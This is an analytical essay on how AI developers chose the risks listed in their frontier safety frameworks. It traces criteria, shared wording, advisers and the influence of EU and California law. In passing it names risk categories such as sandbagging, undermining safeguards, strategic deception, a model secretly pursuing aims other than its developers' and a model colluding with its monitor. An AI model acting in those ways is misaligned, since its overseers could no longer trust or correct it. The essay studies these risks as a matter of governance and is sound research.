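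A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe. OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons because the necessary knowledge is secret and there are physical barriers to building a bomb. These reasons correspond roughly to the measurability and plausibility criteria, and both are open to disagreement. OpenAI allows itself to "construct or adopt" tests, so a classified test built by a government laboratory could meet the measurability criterion. Its definition of the nuclear category also includes help in gaining access to a nuclear threat undetected, which a model might give without knowing how to build a weapon. Amazon and Microsoft kept nuclear weapons on their lists, although the physical barriers are the same for them.

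Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends mostly on severity, since a stolen election may injure nobody. OpenAI judged automated AI research more leniently. When it made this a separate category, it called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which covers three of the five criteria. On severity, it wrote only that the consequences could be severe and hard to predict. Faster research kills people only indirectly, when it later leads to a weapon, an attack or a system that people cannot control.

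OpenAI's choice of category for automated research is debatable, because the same facts could have supported either one. Its research categories include capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. OpenAI describes automated research in similar terms, with new capabilities appearing faster than its oversight can cope with. If indirect harm is enough to justify tracking a capability, persuasion should qualify too, since it can also lead to other dangers.

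Whether discrimination does enough damage to count depends on how many people it affects and how much each loses. Suppose many employers screen applicants with the same biased model, and 2 million people each lose $5,000 a year. The losses would take 20 years to reach $200 billion. If 20 million people each lost $10,000 a year, they would reach $200 billion in one year. OpenAI's "net new" criterion allows for old harms on a new scale, so discrimination could meet it even though prejudice is much older than AI. Developers can probably test for bias more directly than they can test for help with a pathogen. The main reason to leave discrimination out is that people can correct it by changing the model and compensating the victims, which is a fair reason provided somebody notices the bias.

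Under a strict reading that requires direct harm and good tests, OpenAI's criteria cover biological weapons, cyber attack and little else. Cyber attack qualifies because it can disrupt many systems at once and developers can test a model's hacking skills on practice targets. A looser reading adds automated AI research, persuasion and perhaps autonomous replication. OpenAI's published list includes automated AI research but leaves out persuasion, which fits the criteria only if they are read loosely for the first and strictly for the second.

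### Which came first

OpenAI announced its first four categories in October 2023. It stated the five criteria 18 months later, and its change log presents them as new, so they cannot be why biological weapons and cyber attack were on the original list. According to a footnote, Meta's framework, published two months earlier, partly informed the criteria. The Forum published its four features in June 2025, in what it described as a survey of existing practice, so one would expect them to fit the frameworks.

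A rule written afterwards can still be a good rule. People often recognise clear cases before they can explain what makes them clear, and Shevlane and colleagues had already combined extreme harm with testability in May 2023. It matters more whether applying the rule has ever given a developer a result it did not already have, and there is little evidence that it did so for OpenAI. All three categories that OpenAI tracked from April 2025 had been part of its older framework under some name. It did add sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, but without thresholds. OpenAI therefore had a shorter list of binding categories after it introduced the criteria, with no new dangers on it.

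OpenAI also acknowledges outside influence. It says it bases its choice of categories on internal research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, outside experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, as well as on "relevant legal and policy mandates".

### Signs of original work

Meta instead began by defining catastrophic outcomes, then mapped the causal pathways to each one and looked for threat scenarios that might be enough to cause it. When Meta assesses a model, it asks whether the model has the capabilities a scenario requires and whether the model would "uniquely enable" that scenario. One outcome is the automated takeover of an entire corporate network that follows best practice, with fully patched software and multi-factor authentication.

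This method makes copying harder, because every entry needs its own explanation of how the harm would happen. Meta's list covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It left out persuasion, which OpenAI tracked at the time, and had no separate category for automated AI research, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for it. A developer that confirmed the core dangers for itself but was unconvinced by the rest would have produced a list like this.

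Meta still had to choose which outcomes to start from, and people who know the earlier lists will tend to think of the same ones. Working backwards can also miss some kinds of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related technique, the fishbone diagram, which maps the possible causes of an event. It reports that the technique is useful when uncertainty is high but poorly suited to risks that arise from non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers. A company using this kind of method is therefore likely to identify risks from weapons before it identifies the risk of an arms race.

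xAI's method was also partly its own. It set thresholds for catastrophic misuse in expected deaths and economic damage. With specialists from SecureBio, RAND and other organisations, it identified five critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons at which its models must not give substantial help. The originality is in how xAI analyses the danger, since the danger itself was on every earlier list.

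Cohere went further and rejected some of the usual categories. It left out nuclear and radiological risks, autonomy, and self-replication because it considered the research on them immature and lacking clear threat models. Other developers might disagree, but Cohere had evidently considered these risks before leaving them out.

Magic's and NVIDIA's lists suit their businesses, but this is weaker evidence of independent analysis, because a list can suit a company's products without having been derived from them. Magic's emphasis on cyberattacks over biological weapons fits a maker of coding models. Its other entries, AI research and autonomous replication, also make sense for a coding company, but all three of the earliest frameworks had already mentioned them. NVIDIA adjusts its list to a model's intended use. It also plans to interview its engineering teams about early warning signs of risk,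 which could reveal risks that no developer has listed.

### Explanations that are missing

A developer that had worked through the possible dangers would also have a list of those it rejected and its reasons. Few developers have published either. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, looked for such reasons in twelve developers' safety frameworks. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compares the frameworks with practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

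They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each of the 12 frameworks received a score on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 50% that it addresses it moderately with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Weighted averages then give a score for each group of criteria and each company. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the results for consistency.

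Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The results for identifying risks matter most here:

- Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had excluded certain risks.
- Nine of the twelve scored 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%.
- No company published scores for how likely or how severe its risk scenarios were.

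Stelling and colleagues also observe that OpenAI and Meta give criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the risks they excluded fail to meet them. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is hard to follow for the same reason.

Meta did better on a separate criterion about finding new risks after release. It scored 63%, the rounded average of 50% for having a process to look for them and 75% for having a way to act on what it finds. G42 and Cohere came next with 25% each. Meta's process includes workshops where outside experts propose new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, and Meta designs new assessments if they find any.

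These low scores don't prove that the companies skipped the analysis. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so they didn't count work that a company did privately or published elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended adversarial testing in a 2022 research paper, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it was still a regular practice. The standard was also deliberately demanding, since it came from industries with decades of experience.

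The scoring provides limited evidence about independence. Its coverage criterion rewards companies that include cyber attack, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research with loss of control. A developer could therefore score well on coverage by adopting the standard list without any thought, while one that reached an unusual list by careful analysis would start at a disadvantage. A company earns credit for excluding a risk only if it supports the exclusion with research literature, a transparent threat model or named outside experts, which is probably why Cohere scored no more than 10% despite giving its reasons.

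The results also involve judgement. Google DeepMind was the only developer to cover all four domains, and it divided loss of control more finely than most. The published guidance appears to give credit for this under exclusions as well, yet Google DeepMind is not among the three developers that scored above 10% on exclusions. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, which came third overall, write its framework. Rankings change with the method too. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on much more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

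In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute judges the companies more favorably on unknown risks. It credits Google DeepMind with a promise to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe harm. But it agrees with Stelling and colleagues about the original choice of categories, and it found no formal method behind Google DeepMind's selection.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Even careful, independent analysis would list only the dangers that people thought of. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider this a basic flaw in the frameworks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, published the essay as its authors' own view. The three writers reviewed five frameworks, including OpenAI's 2023 version rather than its successor.

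They compare developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield. A careful walker has to avoid the mines she can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones she cannot detect yet. In their view, developers attempt the first task, make some progress on the second and largely ignore the third.

Part of their argument is that AI models are general reasoners whose abilities tend to rise together. A model that has just crossed a threshold on the list may well have crossed another that nobody wrote down, and safeguards designed for the first may do nothing about the second. There can also be several routes to the same harm. A model might help create a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any skill, or long-term planning and delegation. A developer that tests only for biology knowledge could miss the other two.

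Collman and colleagues also saw a contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Elsewhere in the policy, it promised to make a compelling case that none of the threat models it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from extreme persuasion was below a stated percentage, but they did not think ignorance of the risk could justify leaving it out.

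Three companies give similar reasons for leaving risks off their lists. Anthropic did not understand persuasion well enough to include it, Cohere found the research on self-replication immature, and OpenAI requires that any risk it tracks be measurable. Developers that exclude poorly understood risks will tend to agree because they depend on the same research. Their lists could therefore match even if each company did its own analysis, and the match would partly reflect which risks researchers had already studied. Biological risk, for example, had established experts and threat models before AI companies began to test for it.

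Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate their total risk, including an allowance for what they have missed. Developers have no long record of failures to calculate from, so a percentage for unknown dangers could look more precise than the knowledge behind it. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if the developer publishes it, because others can then challenge it and the developer can update it.

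Other industries have methods for finding hazards that aren't already on a list. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through each part of a process and ask what would happen if something were missing, or if there were more or less of it than intended. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such methods assume a system with clear limits and a predictable design, which a general-purpose model lacks. Lists of known AI risks can reduce blind spots, but they may also seem more complete than they are. Records of past incidents are biased because people mostly report the ones that attract attention.

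The Forum's defence is that a framework covers only the most severe risks and is open to change. Companies can add a danger when they learn more about it, as Google DeepMind did with manipulation and Meta with loss of control. This is a good answer for dangers that build up gradually or appear first in weaker models, but it is less convincing for sudden ones. The Forum says the risks that belong in a framework typically give developers too little warning to react, so a revision could come too late for an unlisted danger of that kind. According to The Free Press Journal, much of the framework that OpenAI set out to rewrite in August 2026 still dated from 2023.

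Developers can reduce this problem with safeguards that don't require them to identify the danger in advance. For example, the broader monitoring that OpenAI introduced that summer could catch a model doing something harmful that no one had thought to test for, although people would still have to recognise the harm.

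## Did later developers copy earlier ones?

Few developers have published the analysis behind their lists of risks, perhaps because many of them started from someone else's list. By the end of 2023, a company that needed a safety framework could read Anthropic's and OpenAI's, along with METR's proposal for what such a policy should contain. Most of the later developers published their frameworks in early 2025, more than a year later, and some of them had clearly studied these texts.

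### Shared wording

The clearest borrowing from another company is in Microsoft's first framework, from February 2025. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used the same four risk levels as OpenAI's December 2023 framework and, like OpenAI, rated models before and after safeguards. The two companies' scales for weapons risk also rise in similar steps, from helping an expert with a known threat to enabling a highly dangerous new one.

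The table shows some of the closest matches. The quotations from G42, Magic and Anthropic come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Subject | Text with the earlier date | Text with the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help at the medium level | OpenAI, December 2023: "existing experts" | Microsoft, February 2025: "an existing expert" |
| The worst weapon | OpenAI, December 2023: "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Microsoft, February 2025: "highly dangerous novel threat" |
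| The worst cyber attack | OpenAI, December 2023: "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Microsoft, February 2025: "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" |
| A novice | OpenAI, December 2023: "introductory undergraduate biology course" | G42, February 2025: "only introductory biology experience" |
| Faster AI research | Magic, July 2024: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling" | Anthropic, May 2025: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
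| Serious hacking | Microsoft, February 2025: "novel zero-day exploit chains", "complex malware" | Anthropic, May 2025: the same two phrases |

Some of these matches are much better evidence of copying than others. If half of all writers on a subject would use a phrase anyway, finding it in two texts can at most double the odds that one drew on the other. If only one in 50 would use it, the match can multiply the odds by up to 50. "Hardened targets" is ordinary security vocabulary, so that match is weak evidence. The other two are stronger, because "existing expert" is an odd phrase when "expert" alone would do, and the introductory biology course is a fairly arbitrary example of basic training.

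Microsoft seems to have drawn on more than one company's framework. Its highest autonomy level describes a model that automates AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs", a comparison Google DeepMind had made for the same purpose in May 2024. Microsoft also shares two phrases about hacking with Anthropic. METR quotes them from a version of Anthropic's policy published three months after Microsoft's framework, but Anthropic had listed cyber operations since October 2024, so Anthropic probably used the phrases first. Microsoft's framework has phrases from three predecessors, which suggests that Microsoft surveyed the existing frameworks and chose from them.

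The match between Magic and Anthropic is harder to explain. Magic published its policy in July 2024. Anthropic had only an early guess about ASL-4, and no threshold for automated AI research, until October of that year. Magic published the phrase first, unless it has since rewritten the sentence. But both phrases build on "effective compute", a measure Anthropic had used since 2023, so Anthropic did not necessarily copy the much smaller company.

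Still, the two texts share seven consecutive words, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. A shared draft or adviser would explain it, though no public document identifies one. METR could plausibly have been the adviser, since it had advised Anthropic and was working on the subject at the time. On 16 May 2024 METR advertised for engineers to build new tests of AI research ability, and the next day Google DeepMind published its framework with a separate domain for machine learning R&D. The timing suggests that several organisations began addressing the danger together, but it doesn't show which of them started.

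### A policy with blanks to fill in

METR also wrote sample policies. One of them, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. The developer fills in test scores, thresholds and the names of responsible committees. On its index of company policies, METR describes its drafts as illustrations rather than recommendations, and offers to support developers that are considering a policy.

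Several passages in the template closely match Microsoft's framework.

| Subject | METR's template | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a model's full ability | "a multi-agent setup"; "whatever tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success" | "a multi-agent setup"; "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" |
| Testing in earnest | "a good-faith attempt to determine what capabilities our models could have" | "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model" |
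| Reporting a model's limits | "what tasks the model robustly cannot complete" | "tasks that the model robustly fails to complete" |
| Guarding against theft | "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats" | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |
| Announcing changes | "made public at the same time that we adopt them" | "made public at the same time as we adopt them" |

These matches are closer than any between Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft's document is also structured like METR's template. Under the template, a developer first runs benchmarks of general ability that take little effort to run, and moves to intensive testing only if the model does well. Microsoft also begins with general benchmarks, which it calls leading indicators, and follows them with a "deeper capability assessment". OpenAI's 2023 framework has no such first stage. Microsoft and METR also both call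 for new tests at least every six months, to catch improvements made after the main training.

The template is undated but cites work from December 2024, so the published version is at most about two months older than Microsoft's framework and may be newer. METR could have borrowed from Microsoft, or both could have used an older METR draft. The text more likely passed from METR to Microsoft, because METR wrote its template for companies to adapt. Microsoft does not mention METR, but says "internal and external experts" advised it on its list of capabilities.

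Almost all the matching passages concern procedure, and a company can copy a paragraph about testing while still deciding for itself which dangers to test for. However, the template also lists chemical and biological weapons, advanced cyber attack and automated AI research, and leaves space for more. A developer that kept this list unchanged would have the three categories that METR later found most common.

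This makes METR's surveys harder to interpret. In August 2024, METR reported that the first three policies shared four threat models. Its template includes three of the four, leaving out autonomous replication, and in December 2025 METR reported that those three were the most common. If developers used the template, METR was partly measuring its own influence. That influence on the lists was limited, though. Of the seven developers that published their first frameworks in early 2025, only Microsoft and Amazon have all three categories.

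### Passages with no counterpart

Parts of the later frameworks have no obvious source. Microsoft measured autonomy by how long a task takes a person: less than an hour for software tasks at the low level, a few hours at the medium level, and several days at the high level. OpenAI had instead described kinds of task, such as renting a server or improving the code used to train models.

Microsoft also left out persuasion, which OpenAI, whose wording it had borrowed, was still tracking in February 2025. Microsoft wanted to concentrate on capabilities that could appear in the short to medium term, and left risks that vary with culture and use to its wider governance programme. A year later, after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, Microsoft added thresholds for harmful manipulation and loss of control, perhaps for legal reasons.

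Other developers also wrote thresholds that nobody else has. Meta's third cyber outcome is large-scale fraud, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a long relationship with the victim before taking their money. One of Magic's cyber thresholds is met if a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

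xAI's thresholds are the most distinctive, because they are test scores. It accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it requires that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they know under pressure. xAI had help here too. It built the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its test for sycophancy (excessive flattery of users) uses a method that Anthropic introduced.

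These original passages rule out wholesale copying, but they don't show that the developers chose their categories independently. For example, Meta, Magic and xAI all listed cyber attack, which had been on every major list since 2023. Each wrote its own description of what the attack would look like or how to test for it.

### Advisers, forums and former colleagues

Publication dates don't always show who influenced whom. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original public proposal for such policies, came out on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy. But Anthropic had already credited the work of ARC Evals (now METR) on the idea, so ARC Evals must have influenced Anthropic through drafts and conversations before either text was public.

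The table gives the help and sources that developers or their advisers have disclosed.

| Framework | Disclosed help or sources |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | ARC Evals, for advice and replication tests |
| OpenAI, 2023 | ARC Evals' proposal, through a link |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | METR's advice and proposal, a UK government paper, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "The broader conversation on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" |
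| Microsoft, 2025 | The Seoul commitments, unnamed experts, and the Frontier Model Forum for security practices |
| G42, 2025 | SaferAI, as SaferAI has disclosed |
| xAI, 2025 | SecureBio, RAND and other organisations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Meta's framework, outside experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum |

METR's comparison covers thresholds rather than acknowledgements, so it does not establish what help the other developers had. The disclosed links show that later developers also influenced earlier ones. OpenAI published its first framework 14 months before Meta did, but drew on Meta's when it wrote its criteria for tracked categories.

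Google DeepMind also became less specific in acknowledging earlier work. In 2024 it cited particular predecessors, but in February 2025 its main text referred to a "broader conversation" and set out the "core components" of safety frameworks in general. By then, safety frameworks had become a recognised kind of document with standard parts, so a company could write one without relying on any single predecessor.

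The Frontier Model Forum traces the idea of frontier AI frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023. The Forum gave its members another way to learn from one another. Its biosafety brief of May 2025, which described a shared threshold, drew on discussions among member companies and biosecurity experts. All six members had already published their first frameworks by then, but earlier discussions could have influenced them. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, published their first frameworks in the same month with the same three categories. Neither had much time to copy the other's finished text, so they probably drew on common sources.

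People also carried ideas between organisations without leaving citations. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, whose work at ARC informed Anthropic's policy. Former colleagues may describe a danger in the same words because they worked out the description together, which would look like copying to someone comparing their documents.

### Anthropic's claim

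Anthropic claimed some credit for other developers' policies when it published the third version of its own in February 2026. It wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards, and to see similar policies become voluntary standards or inform laws. It concluded that this had partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months.

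OpenAI's framework came out 90 days after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's came out about eight months after Anthropic's, so "a few months" fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. The order is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but other influences on OpenAI date from the same period. OpenAI had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, prepared a statement for the UK summit in October, and read ARC Evals' proposal by December. OpenAI too invited imitation, by urging other companies to adopt "similar approaches".

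All four risk categories that OpenAI tracked in December 2023 had precedents in its GPT-4 system card, which covered weapons, cybersecurity, influence operations and ARC's replication test. The card appeared six months before Anthropic's policy, so OpenAI didn't need Anthropic to identify which dangers to include. Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to publish a framework, and perhaps the framework's form. Anthropic's claim is limited to the framework as a whole.

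Anthropic has a stake in this account, since it was listing the policy's successes while weakening its commitments to pause. But it also acknowledged that another part of its plan had mostly failed. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments that a danger was real, but the evidence was too ambiguous. By Anthropic's own account, then, the policy did more to get other developers to write similar policies than to create agreement about when a model is dangerous.

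It also had some effect on safeguards, according to Anthropic. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with weapons. It says some companies later adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, and cites OpenAI's account of GPT-5.

If companies imitate stronger policies, they may imitate weaker ones too. In April 2026, Meta weakened its pledge to stop development, soon after Anthropic had loosened its own. Meta may have followed Anthropic, but both companies also faced the same competition, which would explain the changes equally well.

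### A list from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, did not sign the Seoul commitments, so its list could in principle serve as an outside check. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It covers seven areas:

- cyber attack
- biological and chemical risks
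- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory built on earlier work, citing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR in its opening paragraph, along with a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues. Its agreement with American companies about the dangers of biological weapons and cyber attacks is therefore not fully independent evidence of those dangers.

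The laboratory's list looks closer to the research literature than to the shorter lists that most companies had drawn from it. Six of the laboratory's seven areas, all except collusion, match the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues described in May 2023. Its July 2025 report covered persuasion after OpenAI had dropped it and before Google DeepMind added it.

The laboratory tested for collusion by studying groups of AI agents that work together to defraud people, for instance by impersonating someone the victim trusts. OpenAI also mentions collusion in its research categories, but its concern is a model conspiring with another model that is supposed to monitor it. The Shanghai researchers classed collusion as a systemic risk and gave it no danger rating, because they did not think it could be judged from a single model's capabilities. Company frameworks depend on tests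 of single models, which is one reason they might miss collusion.

The laboratory also set thresholds in its own way. For each danger, it considers where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities make the harm possible. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line" gives early warning of it. The researchers tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks.

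In its summary of results, the Shanghai laboratory describes its test for "uncontrolled AI R&D" as checking whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing different ones. In most other frameworks, that would count as misalignment. The laboratory may have taken an existing category name and applied it to its own threat model.

The summary of the laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists five areas and omits collusion and biological and chemical risks. The laboratory may just have chosen these five areas for new tests, so the omission doesn't show that it stopped worrying about pathogens. The full report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), still cites the same four organisations. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI's own monitoring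 platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, does cover biological and chemical risks, along with cyber attack and loss of control.

### Copying, learning and shared training

A developer copies a category if it adopts it without checking it, and learns from a predecessor if it examines the category before keeping, changing or rejecting it. The resulting lists can be identical, so the best evidence is whether the later developer adopted the earlier one's reasons as well as its wording.

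Microsoft's weapons threshold looks more like copying by this test. OpenAI had given an example of a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" and explained how much harm it could do. Microsoft kept most of the phrase but left out the example and the explanation. Its table also had a column for deployment requirements in place of OpenAI's column of reasons. Microsoft may have done the analysis privately, but someone who reads only its framework cannot tell how much harm a threat must be able to do to count as "highly dangerous."

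Cohere's framework is a better example of learning, because the company knew the usual categories, left several out and gave its reasons. Meta also looks more like a learner than a copier, because it described its own attack scenarios and later influenced OpenAI. A developer can copy and learn in the same document, as Microsoft did when it borrowed its scale for weapons and devised its own for autonomy.

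Shared training is less visible in the wording. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a paper on risk management. The group included researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford, SaferAI and Concordia AI. SaferAI had helped G42 with its framework, and Concordia AI had co-written the Shanghai laboratory's. The paper came after both frameworks, so it cannot have shaped them, but it shows that advisers to an Emirati company and a Chinese laboratory belong to the same professional circle.

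People in the same field also use the same vocabulary. Shanghai's title shares five consecutive words with *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a paper that compares AI companies' policies with established risk management. All five words are standard terms, so the match is little evidence that either group read the other's work. G42's reference to introductory biology is more specific, but it may not have come directly from OpenAI's framework. An adviser who had read many such policies could have supplied the example from memory, without G42's staff knowing its source.

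## Did law, or the expectation of law, shape the list?

The influence of law is hard to isolate because some of the people who advised developers on their frameworks also helped write the rules for them. A developer may list a danger because it expects legislators to require it, or because a law already does. Legislators may also have copied what developers were doing, in which case the law would match the frameworks without having shaped them. If developers were anticipating or complying with a law, their documents should change after a draft or final law appears, whereas the companies' wording should come first if legislators copied it.

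### Pressure before there was a law

Governments pressed for written policies before they had any law to enforce. Ahead of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and several did in late October. By the time of the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had named the dangers they would track.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, where Google promised to have one. The company had not yet decided which safeguards each of its thresholds required, so it may have hurried to publish before the summit. But neither government gave the companies a list of risks to track. The Seoul text names no dangers, and the UK had asked about practices such as testing and security.

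A California bill, SB 1047, came closer to dictating what went on the list. Legislators debated it from February to August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms", including mass casualties from CBRN weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and comparable harm from a model doing things that would be crimes if a person did them.

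The expectation that the California bill would pass explains little about the list, though it may have given companies another reason to publish something. That expectation gave developers a reason to cover weapons, hacking and autonomy, but Anthropic and OpenAI had covered all three before the bill existed. The bill also did not name automated AI research, which Google DeepMind and Magic listed while legislators were debating the bill. Anthropic added its own threshold for automated research in October, a few weeks after the veto.

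### Two legal definitions

The two laws that matter most date from 2025. The European Commission published the EU Code of Practice on 10 July. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a status the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, companies must always assess four specified risks for such models and also look for others. The definitions are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), an online copy of the text:

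- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to obtain or more damaging
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers

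California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

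| Danger | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified risk | Covered | Biological and chemical weapons only |
| Cyber attack | Specified risk | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | Covered, along with some autonomous crimes | Related abilities in research categories |
| Automated AI research | A possible source of loss of control | Not named | Tracked |
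| Harmful manipulation | Specified risk | Not named | Removed |

The differences between the two laws help test whether law shaped a company's list. A developer responding to the EU law would need to add manipulation, which California's law does not require. Neither law explains why a company would treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, but too late to have influenced the early frameworks.

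### From six risks to four

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, and they revised its list of risks twice before publishing the final version.

| Version | Risks that companies had to assess |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight |
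| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four |

Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*, a law firm's summary, lists the six risks in the first draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) moved automated AI research into the entry on human oversight, as a capability that could make AI progress unpredictable. The final Code mentions AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI systems as one way people might lose control. The Code's definition may therefore not cover a model that stays under human control and only makes research much faster, although this is the danger that worries OpenAI and Anthropic most when they write about automated research.

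The more controversial change was to discrimination, which the drafters moved to a list of optional risks in the third draft, published on 11 March 2025. Their reasons were partly legal. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The drafters thought other parts of the Act and the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms were better suited to such risks.

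The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly, because a widely used model can spread a familiar harm on a new scale. CDT also disputed that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

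CDT objected to relying on other laws because most of them regulate finished products or large platforms. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be responsible for bias that it cannot remove, because the bias comes from the model. Because assessing discrimination was optional, model developers no longer had to define an unacceptable level of it. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, made a similar complaint about child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

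Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, thought the list was already too long. It wanted companies to be required to assess only cyber offence, at least until the next review. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it argued that researchers could measure cyber risk through specific scenarios, but had no established method of showing that a developer had dealt properly with the other three risks. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It thought small open developers would suffer most because they depend on shared scientific methods, while rich companies could produce test results that merely looked relevant.

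*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked only for the removal of harmful manipulation from the draft's list of risks. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product, so testing the model alone reveals little. It also argued that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

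None of these campaigns changed the four required risks. The final Code does name non-discrimination, privacy and illegal content among the subjects that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. CDT's concerns are therefore part of the process, but a company can consider discrimination and still leave it off its list.

### Where the drafters got their list

The drafters based the final list on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and on "international approaches", and did not cite any company's framework. In the second draft, they explained that they wanted risks that major international documents already recognised, and named the G7 code, an international scientific report on AI safety, and work by the UN and the OECD. They also wanted risks that a model's developer could assess, and for which developers, scientists or others had shown that some assessment was possible.

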